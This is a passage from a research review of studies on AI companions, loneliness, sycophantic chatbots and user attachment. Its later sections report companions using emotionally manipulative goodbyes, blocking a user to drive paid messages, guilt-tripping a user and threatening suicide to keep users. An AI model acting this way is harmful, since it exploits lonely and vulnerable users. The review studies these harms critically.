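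A decline in the comparison groups may also account for most of the gap. Yuan and colleagues report a before-and-after difference in loneliness of 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the other groups. If these are proportional changes, as other rows of their results suggest, Replika users wrote about loneliness about as much as before, while the other groups wrote about it far less. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as the others did, but matching can produce the same pattern even if Replika had no effect. If Replika users are fairly lonely in most years, the people who resembled them in the first year would include many who were having an unusually lonely year. Those people would tend to return to normal in the second year, while the Replika users would stay about as lonely as before.

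The matching wasn't especially close either. The largest remaining difference between the groups was 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the usual limit of 0.25 but more than twice the effect of the two-week break on loneliness. Yuan and colleagues checked by eye that the groups had followed similar trends before the first forum post. This makes a slow decline in the Replika users' lives a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a sudden one, such as a bereavement in the month they joined.

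People could also have used Replika for years before that first post about it. Some may have joined a forum because something had gone wrong with their companion. In early 2023, near the start of the period the researchers searched for Replika users, the company removed erotic role-play from the app, which distressed many users.

Yuan and colleagues also analysed people's whole posting histories, and do not mention excluding posts from the Replika forums. A post saying that its writer had lost friends and wondered whether Replika might help would count as lonely language, and most such posts would come after the writer had found the forum. The greater "focus on other people" may have a similar source, because people writing fondly about their Replika use the same pronouns as they would for a girlfriend.

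The software also adds some noise. Its classifiers were right about 90% of the time in tests. If, for example, 2% of posts express loneliness, a classifier with 90% accuracy on both lonely and other posts would correctly flag 1.8% of all posts and wrongly flag another 9.8%. Most of the flagged posts would then be about something else, and a shift in what people discuss could change the count even if the share of posts expressing loneliness stayed the same.

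Aalto University presented the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of AI companions, in an announcement that HIIT republished as *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But the paper states that an observational study of this kind cannot establish true causality.

### What the Replika interviews add

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 companion users once each, recruited mostly from the same sort of online communities. The accounts of change therefore rely on memory, but they show how one person's loneliness could both lead to companion use and result from it. Many participants had first tried a companion during a lonely period, so their loneliness came before their use. One whose partner had died gave a Character.AI celebrity the role of girlfriend, partly because she had the same positive outlook.

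Some later withdrew from other people. One participant no longer felt the need for a circle of friends, saying "I feel like Replika is enough for me". They had tried to put human relationships first, but kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told HIIT that a companion's unfailing support raises "the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort and don't always go well.

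Others used a companion to get closer to people. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he practised with a fictional character who resembled her and found that it helped him put his thoughts in order. Another participant's chatbot suggested reaching out to more people, but the participant had nobody to reach out to. Interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and people in Replika forums are probably more attached to their companions than most users. But the interviews suggest that, for some people, loneliness may both lead to chatbot use and be changed by it.

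### Small effects in both directions

The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots comes from panels and interviews, and probably always will, since researchers can't make people lonely for four months to test whether they start using chatbots. The evidence is still fairly convincing. Folk and Dunn found this effect with both of their measures, and it is unsurprising that lonely people would turn to chatbots.

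Experiments have tested whether chatbot use makes people lonely, and their results are easier to understand when grouped by what the comparison group did. Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT, and Kirk's trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones. Neither found a significant difference in loneliness or social health between versions. The French trial and the two-week break changed whether or how much people used AI, and both found that more use led to more loneliness. Two smaller trials compared a companion with a solitary activity, which was word games in Guingrich and Graziano's trial and a one-sentence diary in the student trial reported by 404 Media. Neither found a significant difference, but both could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the two-week break. Together, the results suggest that whether people use a chatbot affects their loneliness more than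 which chatbot they use. That would make sense if the harm came from what people give up to use one, though these trials differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Selection probably still accounts for most of the gap between users and other people in one-off surveys. In the Character.AI survey, people who used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use. If scores have a standard deviation of around 1.3, that gap is almost 0.4 standard deviations. In the experiment, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. An effect of that size would explain about a quarter of such a gap, but this is only a rough guide, because the outcomes and the people are different and years of use could have a larger effect than a two-week break can reverse.

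Although loneliness and chatbot use influence each other, the vicious circle that Stanford HAI describes would be weak on average unless both effects were large. Suppose that being one standard deviation lonelier raises chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that one standard deviation more use raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations four months after that. After eight months, the initial one-standard-deviation increase in loneliness would have added 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations of further loneliness. Folk and Dunn's participants also used chatbots socially about as often at the end of the year as at the start, whereas a strong spiral across the whole group would be expected to increase use.

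The average could have stayed the same even if some people were using their companions more and more while others gave them up. The participant who kept ending up in bed with Replika may have been in a spiral of increasing use. To find out how many users are in such a spiral, researchers would have to question the same people every week or two and ask a random selection of those whose use was climbing to take a break.

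## Whether AI use changes what people expect from other people

AI use could change someone's relationships without making that person lonelier. A man might see his friends as often as before but tell a chatbot about his problems first, or start to notice how long it takes a friend to understand him. Most of the evidence is about changes in whom people would prefer to confide in, but a few experiments also measure what people expect a conversation with a friend to be like.

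### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments in which 1,951 people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the experiment. On average, people expected a human to give more emotional support but also to be more judgmental, and both expectations predicted their choice.

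In two of the experiments, the researchers then assigned people a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of that choice. The partner was either an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant in the role of listener, and both were told to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

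According to the abstract, interacting with AI increased people's willingness to choose it again. This is true relative to talking to a stranger, but the published counts of each group's choices before and after the chat show that most of the change was among the people who talked to a stranger.

| Partner in the chat | People analysed | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|---|
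| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by about two percentage points after a chat with an AI and fell by about 17 after a chat with a person. This seems to be stronger evidence that talking to a stranger makes people more willing to talk to strangers than that talking to an AI makes them more likely to choose AI. The comparison is rough because the wording changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger", and every group had a chat. If anything, "a human stranger" sounds less inviting, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the 17-point fall.

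People's ratings of their partners help explain the result. Many had expected a stranger to judge them and found that the stranger didn't, so their ratings of human partners as non-judgmental rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.52 for the AI. Ratings of emotional support rose by 1.07 points for the AI but did not rise for human partners. People who had asked for a human found their listener less supportive than they had expected. These listeners were fellow participants who typed about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, so a good friend might well have done better.

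The assignment wasn't perfectly random, because people who couldn't find a human partner within three minutes went to the AI instead. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of those assigned to share their experience with a stranger, often because the partner had left or hardly typed anything, but only about a tenth of those assigned to the AI. Someone whose partner left would probably have thought less of strangers afterwards. Shi and colleagues report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference.

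The experiments also qualify a common finding that people rate AI's emotional support above a human's, which held clearly only for people who had asked for an AI and got one. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. Most companion users chose their companions, so their praise is a poor guide to how other people would react. Even so, among people who had asked for a human, those who got the AI were more likely to choose AI next time than those who got a human.

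### A month of personal conversations

A longer study by the same group is more relevant to friendship, because most people wouldn't call an anonymous stranger after a bad day. It is the 28-day ChatGPT trial of 981 people that Fang and colleagues had already reported. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* also draws on this trial, so all three papers should count as one piece of evidence about preferences.

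On the first and last days, the researchers asked people in the three randomised groups (personal, non-personal and any-subject conversations) whom they preferred for several activities, including "venting/talking about personal issues". People could tick more than one of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference.

| Assigned conversations | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 |
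|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any subject | 80.5% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports that in the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the number of people choosing a human fell by about an eighth, and the number choosing AI rose by more than a third. At the end, a human was still a much more popular choice than AI.

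Shi and colleagues also compared the groups directly. After they adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38). The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high (0.38 to 0.83). Preference for AI also rose significantly more in the group that could discuss anything than in the non-personal group. Preference for humans fell more too, but that difference was not significant.

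The 3.03 probably overstates the effect, because the groups were already different on day 1. In the personal group 31.6% chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group, and chance would rarely produce such a wide gap between groups of around 330. Adjusting for one noisy answer removes only part of a gap like this. The ratio is much smaller if one compares how far each group's odds moved:

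personal: (0.432 / 0.568) / (0.316 / 0.684) ≈ 1.65

non-personal: (0.190 / 0.810) / (0.202 / 0.798) ≈ 0.93

ratio of the two changes: 1.65 / 0.93 ≈ 1.8

Dropout may have caused the initial gap. The trial enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, excluding those who missed too many daily tasks or surveys. People who hate telling a chatbot about their private lives had a reason to leave the personal group, but not a group that discussed other things. If they left, those who remained would be the people most likely to warm to the chatbot, which would exaggerate both the initial gap and the shift.

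The fall in preference for humans is more reliable in one respect, since the groups started within three points of each other. But its meaning is less clear than it seems. Participants could choose both AI and a human, so someone could add the chatbot without turning away from people. In the personal group, at least one person in seven chose both at the start, and about the same proportion did at the end. Someone who switched from "human, in-person" to "no preference" also counted as no longer choosing a human, though they may have been just as happy to talk to one.

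Still, the non-personal group is a good comparison because its members used the same chatbot every day and hardly changed their preferences. Familiarity with ChatGPT or the time of year is therefore unlikely to explain the shift. Confiding in a chatbot every day for a month probably makes people more inclined to confide in one and somewhat less inclined to name a person instead.

### Whether early choices are hard to reverse

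*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* uses the trial to argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that early choices shape later ones and make switching harder. According to the paper, people rarely set out to find a companion. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, mentions being furious with a colleague, and gets a kinder reply than expected. That good experience then leads to others. The paper therefore proposes that chatbots notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support.

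The trial supports the first part of this argument quite well. Nobody told the any-subject group to confide in ChatGPT, and only 9.6% of their conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet their preference for AI rose by 9.5 points, nearly as much as the personal group's. A fairly small amount of confiding may be enough to produce this effect, or confiding may not be necessary if people can choose the subject.

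Shi and colleagues also analysed the conversations and found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. Their odds of choosing it were about twice as high for each standard deviation of validation. But people who share more problems get more validation, and they may already have been warming to the chatbot. Twelve of the 13 behaviours the researchers measured predicted the final choice in the same way, which suggests that many of them reflect how much someone confided.

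The trial did not test the stronger claim that the shift is hard to reverse. Testing it would mean giving people who had confided in a chatbot for a month some good conversations with other people, then measuring whether their preferences moved back. In the short experiments, five minutes with a stranger led many people who had wanted an AI to choose a human next time. Preferences formed over a month could be harder to change than a choice made a few minutes earlier, but in those experiments experience with people shifted preferences at least as strongly as experience with AI did.

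### How hard it seems to be understood by a friend

A person can come to prefer a chatbot because they think better of it or because they think worse of other people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of the second possibility, with 3,075 people. A sycophantic AI affirms the user's views and reasoning whether or not they have merit. To create one, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to agree with users. They compared it with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

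Ordinary chatbots already tend to agree with users, so a language model was used to remove validating phrases from each of the neutral version's replies. The study therefore compared a very agreeable chatbot with one that is probably more reserved than those most people use. The effects might be smaller if the sycophantic chatbot were compared with a typical commercial one.

In the first study, people said they wanted much more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more validation and recognition of their strengths (0.64). They wanted about as much practical information from one as from the other. In the second study, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI rated it no higher than the neutral one for information, but higher for emotional support and validation, which people in the first study had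 wanted more from someone close to them.

The third study measured the effect on expectations in 592 people. Participants named someone they would normally ask for advice about a personal problem, discussed the problem with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that being understood would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were a little larger when the person was a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which included romantic partners.

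An effect of 0.18 is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.34. Participants also answered right after a conversation that took almost no effort, which might have made talking to anyone else seem like hard work. They never had the conversation they were predicting, and such predictions can be far off. In the experiments with strangers, people expected more judgment than they received. If someone calls their sister after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, ten minutes with her might be enough to correct the expectation.

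The feeling of having talked enough could matter more, because it might stop the user from making the call. Someone who has already talked through a row with their boss at length with an AI companion that accepted every point may not see much reason to discuss it again at dinner.

### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about subjects such as relationships, career decisions and habits. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

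Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks, although the abstract suggests a gradual drift by saying that users "became" nearly as likely to turn to the sycophantic AI as to people close to them.

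The gap probably shrank mainly because people thought more of the AI, rather than less of their friends. People with the sycophantic version felt better understood by their chatbot, but they did not feel significantly less understood by other people (d = −0.08). The confidence interval, about −0.23 to 0.07, is consistent with a small decline but not a large one.

Participants also came to feel slightly more understood by the AI over the three weeks, with both the sycophantic and the neutral versions. In Kirk's trial, participants came to feel less understood, whether the chatbot was warm or cold. The results may differ because of the model or the conversation topics, since half of Kirk's participants spent the month debating government policy. Still, the conflicting results weaken the idea that people generally feel less understood by a chatbot as the novelty wears off.

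Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, the measure most directly relevant to human relationships, averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the sycophantic AI and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). The difference is equivalent to about a fifth of people answering one point lower. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result deserves less confidence than one for a main outcome, though it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

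Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In a mediation model, the smaller gap between feeling understood by AI and by people accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But both the gap and satisfaction depend partly on how people feel about others. Someone who had a disappointing week with their family will report less satisfaction and feel less understood by them, which would narrow the gap even if the chatbot had no effect.

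The researchers ruled out fairly well the alternative explanation that a sycophantic AI makes people less satisfied by taking their side in every quarrel, which leads them to think worse of the other person. In an additional study with 1,099 people, a single conversation about a conflict did not increase blame or make people less willing to see the other side. Twelve conversations might still have these effects, and in the three-week study the sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice than the other versions did.

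### The missing comparison with no AI

The researchers report the results for advice preferences and satisfaction as comparisons between the sycophantic AI and the neutral AI. The satisfaction result therefore does not show that sycophantic AI made people less happy with their friends than they would have been without AI. The researchers measured advice preferences every week and satisfaction in the surveys during the study, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys.

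The sycophantic AI may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral AI may have raised it, for example by helping people see a friend's point of view. The figures of 5.51 and 5.70 also come from different people during the study, so they don't show that anyone's satisfaction fell from its earlier level. The same goes for the expected effort of talking to a friend, because everyone in that study had talked to an AI first.

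The neutral design would be better than the sycophantic one under either reading, but only the first would mean that sycophantic AI damages people's view of their relationships. Where the researchers did compare AI use with no AI, they found suggestive evidence of a small benefit to well-being.

### Which AI people pick

If sycophantic AI affects relationships, it matters whether people would choose it. In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without labels and in random order, then choose the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

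Each trial conversation had only three turns, so users chose on a first impression. In Kirk's trial, warm chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement over a month. But in the three-week study, people went on finding the sycophantic AI more helpful and understanding than the others, so agreement may keep its appeal better than jokes and displays of emotion do. The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of styles won't protect them from sycophancy, which is evidently true for just over half of these users.

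### What people said and what they did

People can say they would confide in a chatbot without changing how they behave. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, stated preferences moved by around ten points in the personal group, but Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned subject on how much people socialised. Sycophantic AI likewise made no difference to the time people reported spending with others (d = −0.03). These measures are also self-reported, but they cover what people had recently done rather than what they thought they would do.

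In a five-week study, Microsoft researchers compared 89 people who agreed to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day with 60 who used technology as usual (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*). They balanced the groups on gender, mental health and previous AI use. The active users became more comfortable discussing personal struggles, stress, health and difficult social situations with AI, but both groups rated themselves slightly less comfortable seeking companionship from it.

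One participant had used ChatGPT only for a podcast and some light research before the study. In the fourth week, after a bad fight with their partner, the participant talked to it while crying and "opened up like I hadn't before". That person probably would not name the same confidants at the end of the study as at the start.

At the end of the study, 32.6% of active users agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them, compared with 8.3% of the others. This measure is closer to behaviour than a hypothetical choice is, but the researchers had asked the active users to seek support from AI every day, so some of the difference reflects people following instructions. Both groups disagreed that AI had become a primary source of social interaction and reduced their time with friends and family, averaging 1.34 and 1.25 on a five-point scale where 1 means strong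 disagreement.

Chandra and colleagues also report that attachment rose by 32.99 percentage points more among active users (confidence interval 2 to 64). This is the difference between the two groups' average percentage changes in ratings, not the share of users who became attached. Small changes among people who felt almost no attachment have a large influence on it, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase and moving from 4 to 5 as only 25%. At the end of the study, 40.4% of active users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, though the two groups' scores on a questionnaire about dependence had changed by about the same amount.

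This appears to be the five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano cite as evidence that active users came to like other people's company more. Active users' scores rose by 5.4% and the other group's by 2.2%, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Some participants said the chatbot's advice had helped them get along with people. The groups were so small that the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger, so the result is weak evidence that people's interest in others was unaffected.

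The ChatGPT trial and the study of sycophantic AI found no change in behaviour, but both compared social time only among people who were using a chatbot, so they could have missed an effect of chatbot use itself. The French trial and the two-week break study varied how much people used AI and did find a difference in contact with people, but neither tested whether people's preferences about whom to confide in had caused it.

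### How long the shifts lasted

In the short experiments, within minutes of finishing the chat, people said whom they would choose next time. Participants in the ChatGPT trial answered on day 28, when the daily conversations ended, and those in the Microsoft study completed an exit survey after five weeks. The effect of sycophantic AI on expected effort appeared right after one conversation, and its effects on advice and satisfaction appeared during three weeks of use. None of these studies reports a follow-up after people had spent time without the chatbot. Kirk's single-session study followed up after a month and found that warmth had made no difference to people's interest in AI companionship, but it compared two kinds of AI, not an AI with a person.

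Some shifts also seem to happen quickly and then level off. The change in advice preferences with sycophantic AI appeared early in the study and did not clearly widen. In the Microsoft study, active users who had already been using chatbots more than once a week showed a smaller rise in attachment than those who had used them less. Newcomers may be finding out that a chatbot is a better listener than they had assumed, which people can discover only once. The studies lasted three to five weeks, which is too short to tell whether slower changes follow.

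## How attachment builds up in long-term users

Trials can show that people have become attached to a chatbot, but not how it happened. Interviews are better suited to tracing how someone who downloaded an app out of curiosity came to call it a partner. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 new Replika users repeatedly over 12 weeks, so they could ask about each step soon after it happened.

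The researchers drew on social penetration theory, which dates from the 1970s and holds that two people become close by gradually telling each other more personal things, continuing as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. They had already interviewed 18 people with established Replika relationships, whose accounts roughly followed this pattern. These users began with superficial chat, came to trust Replika and tell it more, and reached a stable stage in which they might talk to it less often but still valued it.

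Most of the new users also grew closer to Replika gradually, but they varied a lot in when they began to confide in it and how the relationship developed afterwards. Technical faults and unpredictable events held some relationships back and ended others. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), identifies four patterns in how much new users disclosed over time.

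The first group's accounts may have been neater because all 18 people in it had ended up attached, so the interviews left out anyone whose conversations had fizzled out. The stages therefore reasonably describe how attachment grows when it does, but they don't show that most users go through them. The thesis also reports that users could find seemingly trivial subjects, such as what they had done that day, personal or intimate. Someone could therefore grow closer to a chatbot without confessing anything they would recognise as a step in the relationship.

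### Four conversations with a new chatbot

People who already have a companion may become attached to another one faster. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI, recruited through Prolific. They then invited those who had shared chat records spanning more than a month to talk once a week to "Study Bot", a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It was told to listen and keep its replies short, and it could draw on earlier sessions. Of the 110 people who had the first conversation, 84 had the fourth.

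After each conversation, participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The table shows how many points lower they rated Study Bot than their own companions, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
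| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Distress at losing access | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings began to converge in week 3, and conclude that as few as four conversations can produce the kind of companionship people have with their own AI. But most of the convergence reversed a drop in week 2. By week 4, the gap in attachment was about the same as after the first conversation, and people were no closer to feeling that they would miss Study Bot as much as their own companion. Of the measures in the table, only depth of disclosure clearly moved towards the level reported for people's own companions. The 26 people who left may have liked Study Bot least, which would inflate the later averages.

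More strikingly, people gave high ratings to Study Bot, a generic chatbot, after talking to it once. Those who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly, which Hwang and colleagues call a carry-over effect. People may bring expectations from one AI relationship to the next and so skip some of the early steps. However, the same pattern would appear if some people rate everything highly, and the study had no comparison group of people who had never had a companion.

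### People who were not looking for a companion

Many people in relationships with chatbots say they never set out to have one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. A language model classified the posts. In 10.2% of them, the writer described a relationship that began unintentionally, most often while using AI for work or another practical task, compared with 6.5% in which the writer had deliberately looked for a companion.

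The other 83% of posts didn't mention how the relationship began. Among those that did, about 61% described an unintended start, which hardly supports the paper's statement that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally". The 61% is also uncertain, because classifications by a second language model matched the first model's only moderately well.

One member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity. The member began adding emoji, then saying please and thank you, then using terms of endearment, and finally called the chatbot Edgar. At no step did the member have to decide to start a relationship, and it would be hard to say which step started it.

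Members also have a reason to say they didn't go looking for a relationship. Outsiders sometimes mock them as lonely or desperate, and many introduce themselves by stressing that they have friends, a job and hobbies. A relationship that grew out of a poetry project may sound more respectable. But the month-long ChatGPT trial provides some independent support for these accounts, since people who could discuss anything they liked became more inclined to confide in AI without being told to.

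### Sixteen young adults in AI romances

The most detailed accounts of the steps come from *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They were aged 18 to 26 and came from seven countries, and the interviews took place in the spring and summer of 2026. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social media app RedNote, and also contacted people who had written publicly about their experiences. Thirteen participants shared parts of their chat histories. A second paper, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), focuses on how the chatbots behaved but covers the same 16 people, so the two papers count as one set of evidence.

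Many participants had turned to AI when they lacked support, for instance after a fight with a parent or when they had no friends at university. Others were curious about a fantasy or had seen a video on TikTok. One woman started by telling Replika that she was worried about a maths exam. Texting it became a nightly ritual, and she stopped playing video games and joining calls with her friends. When she asked whether she would die alone with her cats, Replika told her that she would meet plenty of people, and added "you have me". She said that this was when it became more like a person than a tool.

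The participants valued constant availability and the feeling that someone understood them. Several also liked not burdening anyone else. One woman with depression had hidden it from friends because she thought they preferred her cheerful, but felt she could be honest with Claude. Some of these advantages came from having few obligations to the chatbot. A man who described his relationship as mostly one-sided said he never really asked his companion how she felt.

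In several cases the chatbot took the next step toward a relationship. Claude ended an essay for one participant by thanking "my human partner", and when she asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner. Users also took some of these steps themselves. An 18-year-old told DeepSeek's chatbot that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She insisted for three or four days, until it agreed to be with her.

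Chen and Hiniker argue that companions are designed to hold on to their users, which is plausible for some apps. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. But interviews with users can't show what companies intended. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might generate marriage proposals or sulky replies without anyone designing it to.

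People can become attached to a chatbot without believing that it is human. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika and 30 interviews, describes people who were deeply attached but denied that the chatbot had real human qualities. One member of the Reddit forum regularly questioned a companion about the code behind its answers and said this made the feelings stronger. For some people, though, the distinction between chatbot and human weakened. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants either wondered whether they shared a reality with their companion beyond the screen or firmly believed that they did, and one imagined waking up in his companion's arms after his death.

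### What pulled people back

Seven of the 16 users had broken up with their companion, and five had gone back. Most said they had been lonely. One woman who had begun to doubt that her companion's love was authentic couldn't stay away for more than a few days, because she had nobody to tell when she came across something fun or good to eat. She compared it to taking drugs. A man who returned after about a year thought he would have needed a companion less if he had had a partner or a busier social life.

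Some people found it easier to leave once their circumstances had improved. One woman had started a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot after a break-up. She deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends and no longer needed the distraction. Another participant lost interest once his exams were over. These few cases are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that people often go back because they still have the need that first led them to a companion.

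The chatbot's own behaviour may also matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* proposes that companions appeal to people's wish to give care as well as receive it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. It cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to say goodbye. These replies increased engagement among people from the general population, but this doesn't show that they bring users back after a break-up.

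Chen and Hiniker's participants described similar appeals. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it worried that he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked why. Such pressure can also drive users away. A Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave, which left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

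### How users judge the change

Most of the 16 thought the relationship had been good for them overall, and several said it had made them better with people. The woman who had worried about her maths exam called the relationship a trial run. Her companion kept telling her she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and she said this helped her make many good friends at college whom she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. Another woman learnt to tell a boyfriend when she was angry instead of bottling it up until she exploded. A man whose previous girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone else was at first confused when his companion encouraged it, but came to think that partners should behave this way.

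Some Reddit users report similar benefits. One forum member with borderline personality disorder, which can make small signs of rejection feel overwhelming, was always watching for hidden insults when talking to people and found it exhausting. Talking to an AI companion was restful and left the forum member with more energy for human friends. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed 25.4% of posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting net harm. Those figures come from the most popular posts in a supportive forum, so they are a poor guide to how often users benefit. They still show that many attached users don't see themselves as victims.

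These people may be right about what helped them, but other explanations are possible. Many students make friends when they start college, with or without encouragement from Replika. In the three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who saw Replika as more human reported better effects on their relationships, but they did no better on the social health scale. But researchers had assigned them to use Replika, so the trial is only weak evidence against the claim that deliberately practising with a companion helps.

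Reports of harm have the same weakness, since some users' regret may reflect what other people think as much as anything the companion did. One man wished his relationship had never happened, because other students get through exams without an AI partner. A woman who had begun skipping classes to chat with her companion also felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. Another participant hated lying to artist friends who oppose AI.

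Some people reported both gains and losses. One woman said her companion had taught her to pause when she was frustrated, and that she had become much more patient with other people's anger. She also found it harder to comfort people, after months of receiving comfort from the companion without giving any. She felt guilty that she couldn't separate herself from the companion, and was trying to break away.

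A few participants described changes in what they wanted from a partner. One woman had come to want someone who listens, unlike her former boyfriend. A man now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A third participant, who had never been in a relationship, thought she could accept an arranged marriage without love because she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI. If she used to hope for love in marriage and no longer minds going without it, her values may have changed.

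### What people remember wanting

The interviews can't establish whether companion use changed what these people wanted, because nobody asked them before they began. The man who wanted a more obedient partner said that he had "gradually realized" it. He could sincerely say this if he had always wanted one and the companion made him notice, or if months with a companion that accepted him unconditionally had created the wish.

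Memory makes this harder because people work out what they used to think partly from what they think now. Someone who believes a relationship changed them may therefore remember their earlier self as more different than it was. Some of the events also happened a long time ago. The woman who called her companion a trial run, for example, logged back in to look for her old chats several years after deleting the app.

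Chat histories show when each message was sent, but Chen and Hiniker's participants chose which parts to share, and a message saying "I love you" doesn't show how much its writer cared about friends that week. Repeated interviews like those by Skjuve and colleagues come closer to showing how values change, because they started when people were new to Replika. But those people had already decided to try a companion, and the interviews were designed to study how the relationship formed. To measure that change, researchers would have to ask people what they want from friends and partners before they start using a companion, then ask again later without reminding them of their first answers.

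### When a company changes the companion

Sudden product changes provide evidence about attachment that doesn't depend on users' memories of how it began. When a company changes a chatbot for everyone on the same day, users don't choose the timing, so an abrupt shift in how they feel is probably a result of the update. Such changes are natural experiments, but they also complicate panel studies already under way.

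In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), the company was responding to concerns that children might see it, and later restored some of it after an outcry. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment and proposes that users experienced "identity discontinuity", meaning that the companion behaved so differently that it no longer seemed to be the same one, though they still had the same app and account.

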